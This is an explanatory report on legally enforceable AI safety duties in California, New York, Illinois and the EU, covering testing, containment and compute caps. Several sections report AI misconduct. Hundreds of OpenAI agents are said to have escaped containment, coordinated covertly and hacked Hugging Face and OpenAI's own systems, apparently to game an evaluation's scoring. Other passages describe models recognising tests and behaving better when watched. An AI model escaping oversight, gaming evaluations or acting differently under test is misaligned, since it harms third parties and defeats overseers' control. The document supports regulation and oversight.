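# Enforceable safety obligations for states, companies and developers of emerging technologies

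## What makes a safety duty legally enforceable

A safety obligation is a legal duty to keep a dangerous activity from harming people. Airlines owe such duties for their aircraft, drug companies for their medicines and nuclear plant operators for their reactors. Governments also owe some to their own people and to other states. In the 2020s, legislators in Europe and the United States began writing safety obligations for artificial intelligence, mainly for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which American statutes call frontier models.

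A duty is enforceable when it meets four conditions. An identifiable person or company must owe it. The standard must be definite enough for a court to find that someone fell short of it. Outsiders must have a way to learn of the breach. Someone must have the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine, an order to stop, an award of damages or the loss of a licence. A speed limit meets all four conditions because it applies to drivers, sets a number, can be checked with a radar gun and is backed by fines. "AI companies should act responsibly" meets at most the first, because it sets no definite standard and provides no way to detect or penalise a breach.

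Official language does not guarantee that a duty is legally enforceable. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, sets deadlines for state agencies' work on AI safety and uses "shall" in every numbered paragraph. But its closing lines say that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state. An agency that missed its deadline would answer to the governor, and no citizen could sue on the basis of the order.

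California's SB 53, the first American statute on frontier models, comes much closer. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places duties on "frontier developers" and heavier ones on large frontier developers. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk under ten listed headings. Outsiders can learn of problems from the framework, the report that accompanies each new frontier model, incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees whom the law protects when they speak up. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

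In practice, a safety standard and the means of discovering breaches depend on each other. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents belonging to the developer OpenAI worked together to get round security controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet it is unclear whether SB 53 requires developers to report that attack, or any other incident of the past year, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page supporting a bill to strengthen the law. This is because SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. Much of what the public knows about the events of that summer came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

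### Disclosure, process and result

A safety duty can govern what a company discloses, how it works, or what results from its work. SB 53 imposes disclosure duties, such as publishing a report with each new frontier model, and a process duty, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks. The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the bill prohibited companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. That is a duty to achieve a result, and a company could breach it even if it had completed all the required paperwork. New York has since amended the act to closely resemble SB 53.

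The case for disclosure and process duties is that companies hold most of the technical knowledge. SB 53 therefore relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while officials check the claims and gather information for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law on these grounds as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

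SB 53 lets a company write the standard it must meet. The law fixes the headings of a safety framework but leaves the rigour to the developer, who may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Detailed commitments expose a developer to more penalties than vague ones, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. ARI proposes a duty to achieve a result instead, which gives the public recourse against a company that fails to protect it. But such a duty needs a measure of the result, and the term "unreasonable risk" leaves a judge to decide what that measure is.

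Enforceability also depends on when a rule applies. Some rules apply before any harm occurs (*ex ante*), such as a duty to test or to obtain a permit, while others apply afterwards (*ex post*), above all the duty to compensate victims. Rules that apply afterwards let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay if they choose badly. But these rules work only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the defendant has enough money to compensate them, and both conditions may fail after a disaster that kills thousands.

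Enforceability also depends on who may go to court. Officials can act before anyone gets hurt, but they have limited staff and answer to political superiors. Private claimants have a strong motive to sue and don't need anyone's permission, but they must usually show that they suffered a loss themselves or that the company broke a contract with them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a member of the public who suspects that a company has breached its framework can only report it to that office.

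Binding law and voluntary commitment overlap. The large AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them to. Companies may decline to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta has, but they must still meet the underlying legal duty. Kodama and Chen quote the EU's AI Act, which requires a company outside the code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Such a company can also expect more requests for information.

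### One duty, drafted four ways

Take a simple demand, that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing a pathogen.

A company might promise to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. A customer whose contract includes that promise could sue over a breach, and consumer-protection officials could act if the promise deceived buyers. Nobody else has a claim, and the company can withdraw the promise at any time.

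Written as a disclosure duty, the obligation would read, "Before release, a developer shall publish a summary of its tests and their results." SB 53 requires roughly this of large developers. The attorney general can check online whether a summary is missing and can penalise a false one. But a company that runs a single weak test and reports it honestly has complied. So has one that finds a serious danger, publishes the finding and releases the model anyway, unless its own framework prohibits that.

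A safety duty can be written as a performance standard, such as "No developer shall release a model that, under the state's test protocol, enables an untrained person to produce a listed pathogen." A company that releases such a model breaches the duty even if it reports honestly. The attorney general can sue over the release itself, and in many American courts an injured person could cite the breach as evidence of negligence. But somebody must first write the protocol, and the state needs experts who can run the test and defend the result against the company's own experts.

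A safety duty can be written as a licence condition, such as "No developer shall release a model until the agency has approved its test results." Medicines are approved for sale under similar rules. The agency enforces the duty by withholding approval, and a release without approval is a breach that requires almost no proof. The burden of persuasion shifts to the developer, which must convince the agency or challenge the refusal in court. The agency must also make a judgment that the disclosure duty left to the company, and it will be blamed if that judgment is wrong.

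### The laws and bills that recur

These are the AI measures that come up most often, with their status in December 2026.

- SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.
- The RAISE Act, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, follows SB 53 closely but demands more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
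- The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois's SB 315, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other American jurisdiction requires, as Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later.
- The EU AI Act has a set of rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They have bound companies since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.
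- The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published on 4 June 2026. It would create a federal framework and displace state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).
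- AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is a California bill that would add binding safety requirements, state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and emergency orders to SB 53. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026.
- SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a California bill of the same date from Senator Josh Becker. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may spend on AI research and development, and could set speed limits on progress itself.

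### California from 2024 to 2026

Three of the seven measures are Californian, and the New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's SB 53. In 2024 the California legislature first passed a different bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which placed safety duties on developers before they began to train a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes the following year as a rethink of the state's approach. Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, drew on the report's principles. It was a narrower bill based on transparency, and it passed the Senate by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

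In September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom ordered California's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on four ideas: auditors stationed inside AI laboratories, independent verification of safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report. The executive order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. It revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

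The agency's report came out on 18 November and went further than the order's list. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

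AB 1 and SB 27 followed on 7 December, the first day of the new session. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports both bills, reports in *RTFB*, a close reading of them, that they carry out the state report's recommendations and in places exceed them. Mowshowitz also reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces SB 53, formally co-sponsors both. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, and Newsom leaves office that month. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, and it quotes no opposition from him.

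### Whom the AI laws cover, and for which harms

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The European list is similar but adds harmful manipulation. Other statutes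 cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data.

Legislators use the amount of computation spent on training a model to decide which developers owe the duties. They measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York, Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act use the same compute threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

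Compute is a practical test for whether a safety law applies. SB 53 says a good definition should be simple, let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. A test based directly on danger would meet none of these criteria. The revenue test spares small companies, although the statute's findings acknowledge that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

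Training compute may not track danger. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that compute thresholds have no strong technical basis and will both include models they shouldn't and miss models they should include. President Biden's administration first used the 10^26 figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, many of which will be unremarkable by then. Better methods also yield the same capability from less training, and a small model can gain much of a large one's skill by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and training thresholds don't count that computing.

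Recent evidence suggests that missing capable models below the threshold is already the more serious error. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's training trends in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the article puts most of the year's Claude models, which Anthropic develops, at no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many at considerably less. A reply noted that the largest models may still exceed that threshold. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer, but SB 53 applies its main duties to individual models. A Claude model below the threshold needs no transparency report under the act, however capable it is, and the act only "encourages" Anthropic to report a safety incident that involves it.

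The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency write a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. That definition would target the right thing, but a developer would have to train and test a model to find out whether the law required it to test the model. The EU avoids most of that difficulty by presuming that a model is covered if its training compute exceeds a threshold, and allowing evidence about capabilities to overturn the presumption. The Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

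By Mowshowitz's reading, AB 1 lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. It would also replace the revenue test for large developers with a spending test of over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which SB 53 treats as small, would then owe the full set of duties. The lower compute threshold would cover more models that pose little danger, while the spending test would exempt developers who spend less from the heaviest duties, even when their models are dangerous.

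## Duties to test AI models before use and release

A developer covered by the law must first find out what its model can do. Developers do this with evaluations, which test a model's abilities and tendencies. An evaluation might require the model to answer questions about virology or try to break into a practice computer network. Researchers might also compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave.

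A law on testing has to specify when tests take place, which dangers they cover, who runs them, what result is unacceptable and what the developer must do after such a result. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) specifies little of this. It requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a particular test becomes compulsory only if the company has promised to run it. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework. Their report on a new model needs only basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, so they can comply without testing for catastrophic risk.

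Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", to conduct and document adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Companies may follow the Code to help show compliance, but under its own terms, doing so is not conclusive evidence.

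AB 1, the bill to strengthen SB 53, would also make assessment a direct duty.

### When the tests must take place

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer's own framework determines which modifications are substantial. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so the deadline never applies to a model that only employees use. For such models, the framework must explain how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" internally. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments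 made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The European Commission's Code spreads testing over a model's life. A company that signs it chooses trigger points, such as a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a widening of user access, and runs lighter tests at each one. It must complete a full assessment at least before putting the model on the European market, and repeat it when later developments require the company to update its report to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. The lighter tests could reveal a dangerous ability well before release, depending largely on which trigger points the company picks.

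AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Companies use new models internally to write code and speed up AI research, and Newsweek reports that developers would have to assess and address threats including recursive self-improvement.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The break-in shows why a check at release can come too late. It also exposes a difficulty with AB 1's approach, because an assessment before use still means running the model, and a capable model can do harm during the test.

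### Which dangers the tests cover, and who runs them

SB 53 requires assessments only for the catastrophic risks it lists. AB 1 would add recursive self-improvement to that list, as Mowshowitz explains. The Code names four risks and also requires companies to search for other risks. Companies must consider past incidents, near misses and what anyone has learned about similar models, then write scenarios of how each danger might unfold and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Some testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

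In California and Europe, developers do most of the testing themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to disclose how far they took part, but the developer could report that they took no part.

The Code is more demanding and, as Kodama and Chen explain, requires independent outside evaluators to assess each new model unless it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Both the company's own team and the outside evaluators should have enough staff and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access for further tests and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. AB 1 would instead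 place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers.

### What counts as a failure, and what follows

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every voluntary company policy it examined set thresholds for capabilities such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. The policies called for tighter security and stronger safeguards as a model approached a threshold. SB 53 makes this practice a duty but lets the company set the level of each threshold.

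The Code restricts how companies decide how much risk to accept. They must generally divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must justify the risk they accept and add a safety margin to allow for flawed tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, and the Code sets no score at which a model fails.

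Suppose a test before release shows that a model can plan and carry out an attack on a hospital's computer network without human help. In California, the consequences depend on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to hold back such a model until its safeguards work, releasing the model sooner is a violation. If it promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations", it may be able to release the model with modest safeguards. The developer must still publish a summary of the result and must not make a materially misleading statement about the danger.

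A developer that follows the Code of Practice may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market or restrict access to it, and must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release it must send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and contains all relevant test results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can interpret the results for themselves. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

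AB 1 would require the developer to address the danger before its own employees used the model, and would allow the state to issue an emergency order to stop the model's use or release.

### Companies that write their own standard

SB 53 lets companies write their own standards, so a company can write one with little detail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on federal AI legislation, gives the example of xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, which complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in cursory, general terms. California has no realistic way to require the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. Bullock contrasts the framework with Musk's frequent public statements about the existential risks of superintelligence.

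A framework with few specific commitments is hard to violate. Under SB 53, a company that promises twelve specific tests breaks the law if it skips one, but running only two tests would probably satisfy a promise of "appropriate evaluation".

The problem could spread beyond the three states that already have such laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks. Its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

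Several proposals would let a public body set a minimum standard for companies' frameworks. Bullock notes that the draft Great American AI Act would allow the US Department of Commerce to regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes federal standards that define an adequate framework, with independent checks that companies meet them. The EU's Code already requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which gives officials a basis for comparing a company's framework with its competitors'.

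The case against fixed standards is that they would soon be out of date. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Their answer is "trust but verify", the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out in 2025 and that SB 53 follows. Disclosure comes first, and legislators then use the evidence to write better rules. Bullock also thinks SB 53's light touch is good overall, despite the xAI example.

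The pace of progress supports part of this argument. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, the experts who led the chapter's drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Nine months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities Bullock calls unprecedented. A hacking test designed around the earlier models might have revealed little about Mythos.

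That is a good reason not to write test scores into a statute, but a poor defence of xAI's framework, which has too little detail to provide much evidence for later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. They also acknowledge that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, and that several risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented.

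A minimum standard that an agency can revise would avoid both problems. ARI argued for such standards in 2025 and suggested that agencies base them on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. But agencies need experts to keep a standard current. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and an expansion of the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

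Even a compulsory government test can have little effect if the agency running it is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal for mandatory evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The proposal would let developers release a model if the centre had not finished testing it by a deadline, so the test would constrain them only as far as the centre could keep up with new releases.

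### How much a test result proves

A test that reveals a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model has it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because the testers may not have elicited, or drawn out, everything the model can do. A model may perform far better with suitable tools, better instructions or more computing power while it works, so a hurried or poorly equipped team will tend to underestimate it. The Code lists "under-elicitation" among the reasons for a safety margin. It also requires companies to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place.

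SB 53 gives developers less reason to search hard for risks. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state would have to show that a developer's confidence in a weak test was unreasonable.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked which came from tests. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people.

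A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested matters most when the test measures how the model tends to behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its users. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the model behaved better in those cases. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. A regulator who saw only the drop to 0.4% could overestimate how well the model would behave in ordinary use.

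METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. If agents pursue a good score by means the testers did not intend, the score may no longer measure the ability or behaviour being tested.

Developers and regulators have not agreed on a pass mark. The Code lets companies express a risk as a number or as a grade such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could test equally dangerous models, give them different grades and both follow the Code. Article 55 calls for standardised protocols, yet the Code acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". Terms can remain undefined for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after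 it passed.

For now, courts are better able to judge how a company tested its model than whether the model is safe. A judge can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, gave evaluators enough time and access, and used methods that other developers considered adequate. The judge can do this without an agreed safety threshold, which a ban on releasing models above a certain level of danger would require.

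Test results also count more against a developer than in its favour. If a company releases a model after its own test found a serious danger, anyone who sues it can use that result as evidence, while a clean result doesn't show that the testers looked hard enough. That gives companies a reason to avoid thorough testing, unless the law specifies how thorough the tests must be. The Code does so in part through its rules on access, outside evaluators and open-ended testing. It also requires the company to state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for release, and to keep monitoring the model after release.

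## Duties to contain AI systems during development

Most product-safety rules apply only once a product reaches customers, but an AI model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is still training or testing it. Developers run new models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, and an agent that reaches the internet can damage the systems of people who had no part in the test. A model that never leaves the company can also do research on its own successors. Legislators have therefore started to write containment duties, which require developers to put up barriers that keep a system from acting outside its development and test environment. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have worked under such duties for decades.

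### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the public internet and hacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 700 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. They coordinated an attack that lasted several days, and together they could pursue goals that no single agent could have achieved.

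OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI then began to rewrite its safety rules.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims have not yet been proved in court.

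### What SB 53 required

SB 53 applied to OpenAI. However, California said that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the listed dangers include unsupervised cyberattacks. But the definition applies only to harm on a catastrophic scale, and the National Law Review explains that a loss of control is reportable only if it injures or kills someone.

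AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company also sends the state summaries of its internal-use assessments, by default every three months.

These summaries would have done little in July. An attack that lasts a few days can begin and end between two summaries. They cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could honestly leave out a break-in that it expected to cause modest damage. And a duty to summarise an assessment does not require anyone to build a barrier or monitor the agents.

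### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. A later text of the bill would also have required them to report each AI safety incident affecting such a model to the attorney general.

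SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown duty. In 2025, an Assembly committee proposed a weaker substitute that would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. The amendment was "a disclosure requirement only", according to the California State Assembly analysis. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, now says settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

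A shutdown capability alone probably would not have prevented the attack. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to keep a working shutdown switch, but someone would still have had to notice the agents in time to use it, and the company apparently did not know for days that something was wrong.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The company was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot bypass a company's internal controls.

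OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly. The monitoring duty would cover conduct that could both defeat a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would probably qualify. The duty would not cover an agent that used a stranger's computers without touching confidential data, or one that attacked only its own developer. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI's agents did both, and that they obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems when they attacked OpenAI. OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity would require precautions against attacks on the developer, but its definition of a serious incident would exclude those attacks.

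### The parts of a containment duty

According to the Governor of California, the state's report of 18 November calls for "verified risk-containment protocols" that would let companies shut down their models if needed. The word "verified" matters for enforcement. Under SB 53, a developer describes its precautions and officials read the description. If an independent body had to confirm that a barrier works before the developer relied on it, a developer that used an unconfirmed barrier would breach its duty even if no agent had escaped.

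Containment also depends on the security of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but lets them choose the level of protection. A legal minimum would need regular revision, because the models it is meant to contain are getting better at breaking into computers.

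A duty to monitor is harder to put into law. A court can easily establish that a company left a test unwatched, but would find it much harder to decide whether a company that was watching should have understood what it saw, especially when thousands of agents produce more text than any team can read. A statute could avoid some of this difficulty by setting a deadline for detecting certain events, such as an unauthorised connection to the internet. The deadline would be crude, but a company could know in advance whether it was able to comply.

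A requirement that developers be able to halt a training run is easier to check, because an inspector can ask for a demonstration. AB 1 would go further and let the state order a developer to suspend training, though such an order would achieve little if the developer had no reliable way to comply.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess recursive self-improvement before using a model internally. The timing matters because a model can speed up AI research for months without being released to customers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of this in today's systems and predicts that it will increase competitive pressure among developers and nations. Some developers accept the need for rules. Newsweek reports that a Microsoft white paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research.

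Other bills of 7 December would go further than AB 1. Mowshowitz writes that one of them, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) also reports proposed criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human oversight.

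### How SB 27 would slow AI research

AB 1 would make a developer study the danger of self-improvement and respond to it, while SB 27 would limit self-improvement directly. The legislature has not yet considered SB 27, and the bill's most important numbers are still blank.

The most detailed analysis so far is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They explain that its main limits would fall on "very large frontier developers", meaning companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. In Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker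 says that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but does not name them.

From 1 April 2027, these companies could use no more than a fixed percentage of their computing power for frontier research and development, which includes training new models, running experiments and running the AI agents that help with the research.

The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model to automate frontier research or using its output to substantially improve their training methods. The wait would last for a set period after the last change to the model's weights. During that period, a company could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. If the period were three months and a company finished a model on 1 June, it could sell access that day, but its own researchers could not use the model to automate frontier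 research until 1 September. If the company changed the weights on 15 August, the wait would restart and last until mid-November.

The companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also cover the models' capabilities and include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work.

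The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Before taking any such step, the office would have to make formal findings and consider whether a lighter measure would be enough, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

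A company that broke the rules would face a court order and a daily fine for each violation. The bill caps the fine at the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, but leaves the percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million. A company that already spends billions on research might tolerate that, so whether the fine deters violations depends largely on the missing percentage.

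### A worked example of the compute cap

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research and development, 10 for risk mitigation and 30 for serving customers. If the state then caps research and development at 40% of the total, the company can comply by moving 20 units from research to serving customers. It can also comply by keeping all 60 research units and expanding the rest of its business until it uses 150 units in total, since 60 is 40% of 150.

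| Use of computing power | Before the cap | Company cuts research | Company expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Risk mitigation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Research share | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The cap therefore cuts research computing sharply at first but allows more of it as the company grows. If total computing power doubles every year, it reaches 150 units after about seven months, and the company can again use 60 units for research. After a year it has 200 units and may use 80, more than before the cap. To keep research at 40 units all year, the state would have to lower the cap in stages to 20%.

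A minimum share for safety would work the same way. If the state required 15% for risk mitigation, the company that cut its research would need another 5 units, probably from its customers' share.

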